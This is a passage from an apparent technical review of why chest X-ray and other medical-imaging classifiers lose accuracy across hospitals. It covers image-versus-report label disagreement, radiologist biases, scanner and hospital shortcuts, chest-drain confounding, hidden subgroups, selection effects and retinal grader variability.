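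The direction of the mismatch depends on the finding. For atelectasis, 75% of the positive image labels were not positive in the reports. For consolidation, 63% of the positive report labels were not positive on the images. The simplest explanation is that radiologists see small areas of collapsed lung and don't think they are worth reporting, but call a patch "consolidation" when the history suggests an infection.

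The atelectasis result depends heavily on one reader, though. The first image reader marked 44 X-rays positive and the second marked 165. The final labels have the same numbers of positive, uncertain and negative X-rays as the second reader's, so the senior radiologist seems to have agreed with that reader every time. If the first reader's labels had become the reference, the reports would have had more atelectasis positives (58) than the images (44).

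The table shows agreement as a weighted kappa, in which confusing positive with negative counts four times as much as confusing either with "uncertain".

| Finding | Two image readers | Two report readers | Image labels and report labels | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
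| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The last column isn't from the paper. It uses a rule from psychological testing that two measures of the same thing, with reliabilities a and b, should have a correlation of about √(ab). Weighted kappa is similar enough to a correlation for a rough comparison, although settling disagreements should make the final image labels more reliable than a single reader's, which would raise the expected correlation.

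Agreement between images and reports on atelectasis couldn't have been much higher, because the image readers didn't agree with each other. For consolidation, both pairs of readers were consistent enough to allow a kappa of about 0.66 between images and reports, but the actual figure was 0.22. Unreliable reading can't explain that gap, so "consolidation" in a Cambridge report probably means something different from consolidation on an image read alone.

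Fytas and colleagues suggest that without the patient's history, image readers often use "opacity" for what the report calls consolidation. The senior radiologist who reviewed the disagreements also thought this was common. The totals don't obviously support it, since the image readers' final labels include slightly fewer opacities (187) than the first report reader's (200). But a study can be positive for both opacity and consolidation, so the totals don't rule it out.

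The near-perfect kappa between report readers measures how clearly the radiologist wrote. It is no evidence that the labels match the image, because both people read the same report. If a radiologist wrote "consolidation" about a patch of edema, both readers would mark consolidation and both would be wrong.

### Two sections of one report

A single report can yield different labels depending on which section is read. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists from Cambridge label 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and, separately, the findings and impression sections of each report. The average kappa between the two sections' labels was 0.31 according to the paper's text, though the four values in its table average 0.34. Kappa was 0.20 for atelectasis and 0.33 for pleural effusion, even though one radiologist wrote both sections about the same image.

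The impression is shorter than the findings section and contains what the radiologist thinks the doctor needs. Atelectasis was positive in 179 findings sections but only 98 impressions, and cardiomegaly was positive in 188 findings sections but only 101 impressions. The image labels agreed poorly with both sections, and slightly worse with the impression, the section the CheXpert labeller uses. For consolidation, the kappa was 0.08 with the findings and 0.06 with the impression.

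Switching from one report section to the other could therefore make prevalence appear to change even when the patients are the same. Apparent prevalence could also differ between two hospitals if one expects a full list in the impression and the other expects a single line.

### Why the best model depends on the labels

Fytas and colleagues scored 34 models on the Cambridge X-rays against the image labels and again against the report labels, ranking them by AUC each time. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Seventeen of the models were vision-language models, which learn from images paired with report text. The researchers had fine-tuned ten of these on about 13,000 other Cambridge X-rays, using labels that software extracted from the reports. For Boston, they fine-tuned the same ten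 on MIMIC-CXR's labels.

| Finding | All 34 models, Cambridge | Ten fine-tuned models, Cambridge | Ten fine-tuned models, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Consolidation | 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Lung opacity | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

(Cambridge figures use the first report reader's labels, and Boston figures use the impression.)

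The correlations for all 34 models are high partly because some of the models are useless and come last whichever labels are used. Someone choosing between good models would care more about the fine-tuned ones. On atelectasis, the model GLoRIA ranked first when scored against either report reader's labels but ninth against the image labels. MRM ranked first against the image labels and fourth against the report labels.

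Rankings can change because radiologists do not mention every collapse in their reports. A model that recognises any slight collapse will do well against image labels, but a model that has learned which collapses radiologists mention, perhaps from the absence of tubes, will do better against reports.

Some of the change in the models' ranking is probably due to chance. Against the image labels for atelectasis, nine of the ten fine-tuned models had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.77, with 95% confidence intervals extending about 0.04 either side. The order might have been different in another sample of 650 patients, even if they were labelled the same way. The two report readers' labels produced very similar rankings, but this doesn't rule out chance, because the readers labelled the same reports almost identically.

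Consolidation is a clearer example. A network trained on CheXpert, without any Cambridge data, performed best against the image labels, with an AUC of 0.90. Against the reports, its AUC was 0.77 and it ranked 13th, behind models that had nearly all been fine-tuned on Cambridge reports. Fine-tuning a network trained on six pooled datasets raised its AUC against the reports from 0.75 to 0.78 but lowered its AUC against the image labels from 0.88 to 0.85.

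Cohen and colleagues feared this result, in which local training only teaches a model the local biases. But it wasn't the usual one. Fine-tuning improved five similar networks against both kinds of label, so they seem to have learned something about Cambridge's images as well as its vocabulary.

### Framing, earlier reports and stopping early

Clinical context can also mislead radiologists. *Bias in Radiology* (Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury, 2018) describes ten common biases, three of which are especially likely to affect labels.

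**Framing** means that a radiologist's conclusion depends on how the referring doctor presents the case. Busby and colleagues describe a seven-year-old girl with back pain whose doctors suspected a problem in her abdomen. Two radiologists checked her CT scan for abdominal causes and found none. A third noticed an abnormal area around her spinal cord, which turned out to be a collection of blood.

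**Satisfaction of report** means repeating the conclusion of an earlier report. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a clearly visible round structure that radiologists missed on three successive X-rays, probably because the first report influenced the later ones. Some papers, including *Why we still miss breast cancers*, call this anchoring, but Busby and colleagues use that word for sticking to one's own first impression.

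**Satisfaction of search** means looking less carefully after finding one abnormality. Similarly, a radiologist may stop looking after answering the doctor's question. For example, a radiologist asked to check a catheter's position may confirm that it is in the right place and miss a nodule.

Busby and colleagues cite a review of 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses, which attributed 22% of the errors to satisfaction of search and 6% to satisfaction of report. Another 5% happened because radiologists hadn't looked at earlier studies, so ignoring a patient's history can also cause errors. These are percentages of known errors, so they don't show how often a bias changes a label. Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Spectrum of Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology* that several biases usually act at once, so the percentages may also separate the causes too neatly.

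Experiments show the effect of the clinical history more clearly, since the same radiologists can read the same images with and without it. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues found 21 relevant studies for their systematic review, *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*. Those on chest X-rays had mixed results. In one, five readers of 247 X-rays did equally well with and without the history. In another, six readers of 43 X-rays were significantly more accurate when they had a tentative diagnosis. With a different set of 44 X-rays, a tentative diagnosis helped readers find complex lesions but not simple nodules.

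Busby and colleagues conclude that clinical information helps radiologists find more disease without more false alarms, although Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* mentions studies in which false positives increased. Clinical histories probably help on balance, but they can still cause problems for training data, because a hospital that improves its radiologists' accuracy by giving them fuller histories could also change which images get a positive label.

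### Do hospitals differ in these habits?

Like labelling errors, these biases cause a shift only if they differ between hospitals, and several easily could. Framing depends on how much the ordering doctors write, and Busby and colleagues report that the histories on request forms are often incomplete or misleading. Satisfaction of report depends on how many patients have earlier films, so it should matter more in intensive care than in a walk-in clinic. A hospital that orders many catheter checks gives its radiologists more chances to answer a narrow question and stop. Software could add another difference. *Let us talk about mistakes* lists automation bias, which is relying too much on a computer's suggestion, and it can only affect labels where radiologists use such tools.

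Measuring this properly would take reports from two hospitals and an independent reading of both hospitals' images. Fytas and colleagues come close, because radiologists from Cambridge labelled images and reports from both Cambridge and Boston. Their counts can be used to compare the two hospitals' reporting habits, although they don't make that comparison themselves. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage positive according to each of two readers, except in the last column, which gives the percentage for the findings section and then for the impression.

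| Finding | Cambridge images | Cambridge reports | Boston images | Boston reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 7%, 25% | 9%, 10% | 25%, 8% | 24%, 13% |
| Cardiomegaly | 24%, 3% | 3%, 3% | 4%, 1% | 26%, 14% |
| Consolidation | 17%, 10% | 24%, 23% | 25%, 5% | 5%, 6% |
| Edema | 0.2%, 0.2% | 2%, 2% | 1%, 0.4% | 14%, 14% |
| Pleural effusion | 19%, 18% | 14%, 14% | 24%, 28% | 25%, 22% |

The most striking difference is in consolidation, which Cambridge's own radiologists reported about four times as often as Boston's did. With uncertain labels included, the image readers saw possible consolidation in 18% and 12% of the Cambridge images and in 40% and 26% of the Boston ones, so the Boston patients don't seem to have had less of it. Boston's radiologists probably use the word more sparingly.

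The difference in edema looks even larger, but some of it is a real difference between the patients. The image readers rarely called edema definite at either hospital, but they marked it as at least possible in 4% and 12% of the Boston images, compared with 1% and 6% of the Cambridge images.

These measurements are imperfect. The researchers chose studies to include enough of each finding, and if they used the reports to do so at Cambridge, the sample there would include extra cases of reported consolidation. The two image readers also differed more from each other on some findings than the hospitals did. Still, the consolidation figures are hard to explain without some difference in reporting.

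A result from Jain and colleagues suggests that hospitals can also be quite similar in what their reports leave out. They trained language models to predict from a report's impression what radiologists would see on the image. A model trained on Boston reports did as well on Stanford's test studies as one trained on Stanford reports, with average F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.67. If the two hospitals left out very different things, the Boston model should have done worse. But the researchers adjusted both models' outputs to Stanford's image labels, which would have hidden a simple difference in how readily each hospital's radiologists report a finding.

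Terminology can make an even larger difference in children. *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia in children* describes a study in Pakistan that found pneumonia on 14% of X-rays using the World Health Organization's criteria. Only 1% had lobar consolidation, the classic sign. The other 13% had "interstitial parenchymal changes", a vaguer finding. Another hospital might not count these changes as pneumonia, and could then report a rate of 1% from the same X-rays.

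### Which labels are right?

Researchers often treat image-derived labels as the truth, and Jain and colleagues call theirs the "image ground truth". There is a good case for this. A model given only the image lacks the radiologist's information about the patient, so it seems unfair to mark it wrong for missing an edema that was visible only by comparison with last week's film. Image labels are also easier to standardise, because one group of readers can label images from several hospitals using the same instructions.

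The argument against labelling X-rays without the patient's history is that radiologists don't normally work this way, and do it inconsistently. The two Cambridge readers marked 44 and 165 of the same 650 X-rays positive for atelectasis. More readers would make the labels more stable but wouldn't supply the missing history. The person who wrote the report had more information and was responsible for the patient, so where the report and the labels disagree, the report may well be right about the disease.

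Fytas and colleagues recommend image labels for testing whether a model can detect visible findings, and report labels for testing whether its output matches the interpretation that doctors received. This seems right for a single hospital, but when hospitals are compared using report labels, a drop in AUC could reflect a difference in what radiologists write. Testing against image labels from one group of readers removes that explanation, although a model trained on reports may still have learned the reporting habits of the hospital where it was trained.

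Models trained on report labels often still agree better with image labels than with report labels. At Cambridge, the average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the reports. For pleural effusion in Boston, it was 0.81 against the images and 0.75 against the impressions. Atelectasis at Cambridge was an exception. One reason for the general pattern may be that omissions are hard to predict from the image, so a network mostly learns the visible finding and is scored as wrong when a radiologist doesn't mention it. Fytas and colleagues warn that image labels may therefore overstate how well a model would perform in clinical use.

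Researchers can also try to predict image labels from a report's text. *VisualCheXbert* describes a method for this whose average F1 score was 0.14 higher than the CheXpert labeller's. Nearly half of the gain came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, the finding on which images and reports differed most. The method can recover an unreported finding if it usually accompanies something the radiologist wrote, but not if nothing in the text suggests it.

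Neither kind of label records what happened to the patient. Five radiologists and the one who wrote the report can all agree that an image shows consolidation when the cause is bleeding in the lung rather than pneumonia. Blood tests, cultures or a later CT scan might identify the cause, but doctors order those tests only for some patients, and recovery after antibiotics doesn't prove that there was an infection. For other findings, such as a slightly enlarged heart or a small area of collapsed lung, there may be no later event to check the label against.

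## How do a hospital's patients, scanners and treatments mark its data?

A hospital X-rays certain kinds of patient, on certain machines, often after treatment has begun. These factors leave traces in the images that a neural network can use as shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for such shortcuts in 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the NIH (the ChestX-ray14 dataset) and a hospital network in Indiana.

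| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 12,904 | 30,805 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 63.2 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Positive for pneumonia | 34.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Positive for effusion | 46.1% | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| Positive for nodule | 1.3% | 5.6% | 2.7% |

Pneumonia looks about 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the other two sites, and Zech and colleagues give two reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai images are portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana patient was an outpatient. Mount Sinai's labelling was also looser, because the software counted pneumonia as positive if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Its 34.2% pneumonia rate therefore mixes prevalence shift with annotation shift, in unknown proportions. Looser labelling can't be the whole explanation, because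 it should raise the count for every finding, yet nodules are less common at Mount Sinai than elsewhere. Either the patients differ or radiologists leave nodules out of their reports on people this ill.

Zech and colleagues trained DenseNets on one or both of the larger datasets and measured their AUC for pneumonia on new patients.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
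|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images show pneumonia, so the test could have missed a sizeable drop. The AUCs also make the networks look more useful in Indiana than they would be in a clinic. To catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the Mount Sinai network had to flag 57% of the patients without pneumonia at its own hospital and 91% of those in Indiana.

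The strangest result is that the network trained on both datasets scored 0.931 on the pooled test, far higher than on either half of it.

### Why the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.86

Suppose a program ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. The pooled test has 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the overall rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images are positive. Mount Sinai therefore supplies 91.5% of the positives but only 20.2% of the negatives, and the program's AUC is

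0.5 + (0.915 − 0.202) / 2 = 0.857.

Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a program. The small difference arises because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images (about 36%, judging by the published accuracy figures) than in the whole dataset.

The same counts explain the 0.931. Of all the pairs of a positive and a negative image in the pooled test, 73% match a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative, 18% come from within Mount Sinai and 7% from within the NIH. A program that put every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and then ranked the patients within each hospital as well as the jointly trained network did, would score

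0.73 × 1 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733 = 0.93.

To reach 0.931, the joint network must have ranked at least 98% of the Mount Sinai–NIH pairs correctly. The network trained only on Mount Sinai, which could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia, ranked about 90% of them correctly. Some of the high score therefore comes from detecting pneumonia, or at least from how ill the Mount Sinai patients look, but the rest probably comes from recognising the hospital.

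This extra accuracy has no clinical value. Doctors don't need to know whether a patient in New York is more likely to have pneumonia than a patient in Maryland, and within each hospital the joint network did about as well as the network trained there.

### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues then built five training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia.

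| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, pooled internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rises whichever hospital has more pneumonia, so the networks seem to have learned which hospital that was. If they had given Mount Sinai's images higher scores only because its patients look sicker, their AUC would have fallen when the NIH had most of the cases. This result is the paper's best evidence that networks use their ability to recognise the hospital as a shortcut.

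The evidence that the shortcut worsens performance at other hospitals is weaker. The AUC in Indiana drops from 0.732 to 0.641 in the most unequal set, but the 95% confidence intervals (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730) overlap. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals, where the rates differ almost 30-fold, also had the highest Indiana AUC of the three in the earlier table. Perhaps its much larger training set made up for the shortcut.

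### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not hide the source. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in exposure, processing or file compression affect the whole picture.

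Rafferty and Rajan repeated the exercise with the four main public datasets, using only PA images so that the network couldn't rely on differences in the proportion of bedside films. Its F1 scores were 1.000 for MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, 0.982 for ChestX-ray14 and 0.921 for CheXpert. They report an overall F1 of 0.993, which is higher than the average of the four (0.976), but the network clearly made very few mistakes. Some of the differences it recognised may come from how each research team processed its images rather than from the hospitals.

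Departments within one hospital can be just as easy to tell apart. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers did not know why until they looked through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, and the archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

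That shortcut would be nearly useless here. The dataset has 28,841 portable scans from the wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. The wards supply 94.2% of the positives and 91.9% of the negatives, so a program that knew only the department would have an AUC of 0.51. A network can recognise perfectly where an image came from and gain almost nothing from it, so accurate recognition of a hospital doesn't prove that a diagnostic network relies on it. The networks that name hospitals are also usually trained to do so, and a network trained to find pneumonia may ignore the same clues.

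Recent work has looked for these clues inside networks trained for something else. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) froze image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features, and fitted a simple classifier to predict an image's source from those features. The images came from OpenI, the public Indiana collection, which doesn't record the hospital, so the classifier predicted the names of the folders that held the files, which they call "source proxies". It could recover information about these proxies, but the folders may reflect differences between scanners or only how someone organised the data.

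Removing the source information also made the encoders less useful, and the method that removed the most did the most damage. This could mean the encoders relied on the source, or that the same features carried information about both the source and the disease.

### When one hospital supplies all the sick patients

A network is most likely to rely on signs of the hospital when the hospital alone predicts the label perfectly. Many researchers created this situation early in the COVID-19 pandemic by collecting positive images from one place and negative images from another. Some took their negatives from a collection of images of children aged one to five, while their COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, so a network could score well by using the size of the rib cage to tell children from adults.

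In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues tried to remove the obvious clues by using frontal images, working from files as close to the originals as they could get, and cropping each image to the lungs. They trained one network to tell COVID-19 patients at a German hospital from NIH patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources.

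We might expect an AUC below 0.5 if the network had learned to recognise German images, and if the pneumonia images from the new sources resembled those more than the COVID-19 images did. The perfect internal score is suspicious too, since radiologists can't reliably tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on an X-ray.

The researchers then took both classes from the regional health service in Valencia, Spain, where one team had prepared both datasets. The internal AUC fell to 0.96 and the external AUC rose to 0.63. Matching the sources helped, but the match was incomplete because the pneumonia images came from PadChest, which ends in 2017. Every COVID-19 image was therefore at least two years newer than every pneumonia image.

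These results still don't show directly which image features the networks used. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this by editing images. They trained a classifier on COVID-19 cases from Valencia and negatives from MIMIC-CXR, and it was right 99.1% of the time on new images from the same sources. They then used an image-generating model to replace the signs of COVID-19 with healthy lung in 2,774 of the Valencia images, leaving everything else, including the left–right markers, unchanged. The classifier correctly labelled only 5.5% of the edited images as negative, evidently because they still resembled the Valencia images it was trained on.

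The editing could have left traces that affected the classifier's predictions, so Pérez-García and colleagues ran a control. They trained a second classifier on positive and negative images from Valencia, so that a Spanish source would not indicate infection. It classified 74.4% of the original test images and 76.0% of the edited ones correctly, which shows that the editing did not reduce its accuracy. There is little doubt that the first classifier used the source, at least in this extreme case. The source is much less useful for predicting pneumonia in an ordinary dataset, where every hospital has both positive and negative patients.

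### Is it the scanner or the hospital?

A new hospital usually means new scanners as well as new patients. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, studied two hospitals in northern Spain that owned the same model of Fujifilm machine. Three radiologists labelled all the images by the same criteria, so differences in labelling should be small. The researchers trained a network to detect COVID-19 on 300 images from the first hospital and then, as far as they could, changed one thing at a time.

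| Change | Further loss of AUC |
|---|---|
| Same model of scanner, second hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream scanner at the second hospital | 0.091 |
| General Electric scanner at the second hospital | 0.146 |

By the last step the network did no better than chance. The authors attribute the General Electric result to how that machine converts X-ray exposure into shades of grey. X-rays weaken exponentially as they pass through tissue, so the amount reaching the detector is I = I₀e^(−μt), where I₀ is the amount entering the tissue, t is the tissue's thickness and μ is how strongly it absorbs X-rays. The Fujifilm and Carestream machines take the logarithm of the exposure. Since −ln(I/I₀) = μt, each extra centimetre of fluid changes the grey level by the same amount wherever it is. The General Electric machine has a linear response, so the same centimetre makes less difference behind dense tissue,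 where few X-rays get through.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the General Electric and Carestream machines also process images differently. The first step doesn't isolate the effect of changing hospitals either, since the patients in the second hospital's test set were six years older on average. Each test set also had only 94 images. Still, the study shows that acquisition shift can be severe even when the labels are consistent, and it suggests that a hospital could break a working model just by buying a different scanner.

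### Treatment in the image

A chest drain in an X-ray usually means that a doctor has already diagnosed and treated a collapsed lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. A radiologist then sorted the positive test images by whether they showed a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

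The network's overall AUC was 0.87, but its AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. These figures don't quite fit together. About 80% of the positives had drains, so the overall AUC should be about 0.91 if both subgroups were compared with the same negatives. If the network moved to an emergency department that takes most of its X-rays before treatment, perhaps only 20% of the collapsed lungs would have drains. With the same subgroup AUCs, its overall AUC would then be 0.80 instead of 0.91, although neither the scanner nor the labelling had changed. Castro and colleagues would call this a manifestation shift.

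A chest drain on an X-ray can predict a collapsed lung better than a neural network does. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, collected 3,062 X-rays taken with patients lying down at a Munich hospital. Drains were present in 74.9% of the patients with one collapsed lung and in 12.7% of those with none. A program that detected only drains would therefore have an AUC of 0.81, while existing networks trained on public data scored no higher than 0.778.

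Pérez-García and colleagues also edited images of this kind. Their classifier was right for 93.3% of ordinary test images but only 17.9% of images edited to remove the collapsed lung but keep the drain. The ordinary test set could hardly have revealed the problem, because it contained only 16 real images with a drain and no collapsed lung. A second classifier, trained on other data to outline both the collapsed lung and the drain, was right for 81.7% of the edited images, so the editing doesn't explain most of the first classifier's errors.

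Not every program has this weakness. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a commercial program and got an AUC of 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs. The program did not perform meaningfully worse in any subgroup when they divided patients by drains, broken bones, air under the skin or position. They treated differences of up to 0.05 as unimportant, so a small gap could remain, but it would be far smaller than the gap between 0.94 and 0.77. Reliance on drains evidently depends on the training set and method, so a buyer can't assume that a program has this fault or that it doesn't.

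A network could treat the look of a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia, because hospitals bring portable scanners to their sickest patients. Zech and colleagues point out that this shortcut might work well at other hospitals, which use portable scanners the same way. The network would then do well in an external test, even though its predictions only reflected what doctors already knew when they ordered the scan.

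### Hidden subgroups

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues use the drains as one example of a wider problem they call hidden stratification. A single label often covers several kinds of case, and a network can do well on average while failing on one of them. In their hip-fracture data, a network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 cases were subtle, so missing a few of them barely affected the average.

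Labels can cause the same trouble. The researchers trained another network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with worn joints. Only 60% of the worn joints were labelled abnormal in the dataset, perhaps because radiologists don't always mention them. The same network will therefore seem better at a hospital that sees many patients with metal hardware than at one that sees many with worn joints.

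Hospitals rarely record the features that define these subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that checking accuracy by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, misses failures caused by unrecorded image properties. Software can sometimes find the subgroups without these records. When Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's features, drains appeared in 84% of images in the cluster with few errors and 17% of images in the cluster with many. The same method found nothing useful in the bone X-rays.

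### Who gets an X-ray, and which images researchers keep

Selection can create a shortcut even if the patients, scanners and radiologists are typical. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 10% have pneumonia and 10% have an enlarged heart, and the two conditions are unrelated. Ten people have both, 90 have only pneumonia, 90 only an enlarged heart and 810 neither. The local hospital X-rays everyone with either condition, because they feel ill, and one in ten of the rest.

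Among the 271 people the hospital X-rays, 10% of those with an enlarged heart have pneumonia, compared with 53% of those with a normal heart. A normal heart is therefore a sign of pneumonia in this group, and a program that used only heart size to detect pneumonia would have an AUC of 0.71. In a screening programme that X-rayed the whole town, its AUC would be 0.50. The labels are correct and any given patient's images would be the same in both places, so the difference comes only from who gets an X-ray.

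Hospitals differ in which patients they see and how often they image them. Outpatient clinics mostly see people well enough to travel, while wards see people whom a doctor decided to admit. Inpatients may also have an X-ray every day, so a few very sick people can account for much of a dataset. Mount Sinai's data has 3.3 images per patient, compared with 1.03 in Indiana's.

Researchers then select again from the hospital's images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues kept one examination per COVID-19 patient, from the most severe stage. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues kept a COVID-19 image only if three radiologists could see the disease in it and a later X-ray showed it progressing. Their controls had no symptoms or abnormal findings. Both choices make the labels more trustworthy but remove the doubtful cases that are common in routine practice. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained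 on a hospital's messy archive might score higher on a hand-picked external set than on that hospital's own patients.

### Age, sex and access to care

The public datasets have very different mixes of patients. Rafferty and Rajan report the age and sex of the patients in the PA images, and a DenseNet's AUC for each group when trained and tested on the same dataset. Each cell gives the group's share of the dataset, then the AUC averaged over six labels.

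| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34%, 0.798 | 45%, 0.901 | 53%, 0.913 |
| Men | 66%, 0.853 | 55%, 0.933 | 47%, 0.958 |
| Under 40 | 19%, 0.597 | 32%, 0.851 | 6%, 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 49%, 0.883 | 56%, 0.938 | 31%, 0.966 |
| 65 and over | 32%, 0.746 | 12%, 0.612 | 63%, 0.824 |

These gaps could lower accuracy at a new hospital even if the scanners and labels were the same. The ChestX-ray14 network had an AUC of only 0.612 for older patients at its own hospital, and nearly two thirds of PadChest's patients are in that age group.

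Rafferty and Rajan conclude that networks do worse on groups with few training examples. That fits ChestX-ray14's older patients, but it doesn't fit PadChest. Women are the majority there and have the lower AUC, and people aged 65 and over have a much lower AUC than those aged 40 to 64 despite being twice as numerous. Older people often have several conditions at once, which may make their X-rays harder to read however many of them are in the training data. Some of the gaps may also be noise, since PadChest's test set would include only about 130 people under 40, divided among six labels.

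A lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean more missed disease, and the sex that a network is more likely to underdiagnose varies between datasets. At the cut-offs that Rafferty and Rajan used, the ChestX-ray14 network missed 19% of positive labels in women and 11% in men. In CheXpert and PadChest, the miss rate was higher in men (25% in both) than in women (22% and 21%, respectively). One of the six labels is "no finding", so not every missed label is a missed disease.

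Underdiagnosis by doctors is harder to detect because it becomes part of the reference standard. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists underdiagnosis that varies between groups among the known causes of hidden failures. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and radiologists report it in 90 of the first group and 70 of the second, perhaps because the second group has less detailed request forms or no earlier X-rays for comparison. A network that reproduced the reports perfectly would have an AUC of 1 in both groups but would miss three times as many sick people in the second. If radiologists at another hospital diagnosed both groups equally well, the network would appear to perform worse there because the reference standard was better.

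Access to care also affects how a disease looks on scans. People who struggle to see a doctor may arrive later, when their pneumonia has spread further and is easier to spot, so a model could get a misleadingly high AUC at a hospital that serves them. People who never reach the hospital don't appear in its data, so testing on that data can't measure how well a model would work for them.

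## Do the same causes act in other kinds of medical imaging?

Other imaging fields rely less on radiology reports for their labels than chest X-ray research does. Eye-screening programmes have graders rate each photograph on a fixed scale, and cancer datasets often use biopsies. Models in these fields also lose accuracy at new sites, but the main cause varies. The retinal studies mostly find problems with the grades, whereas a software upgrade can make a breast cancer detection program less accurate even if the labels stay the same.

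### Retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Graders look for microaneurysms (tiny red dots where a vessel wall bulges), bleeding, and yellow fatty deposits called hard exudates. The international scale grades the disease as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and researchers usually count moderate or worse as "referable".

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs for retinopathy independently, then discuss every disagreement until they agreed. Each specialist alone had found only 74–82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse, and their majority vote had found 88%. False alarms were rare. The majority vote missed 25 cases, and in 22 of them the vote was for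 no retinopathy.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the consensus on 193. Missed microaneurysms explained 36% of these differences. Most of the others were about whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact (20%), or whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage (16%). The distinction between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate. Dust on a lens can leave the same spot on many photographs, so graders at one clinic may keep making the same mistake, and differences between cameras would then cause differences between labels.

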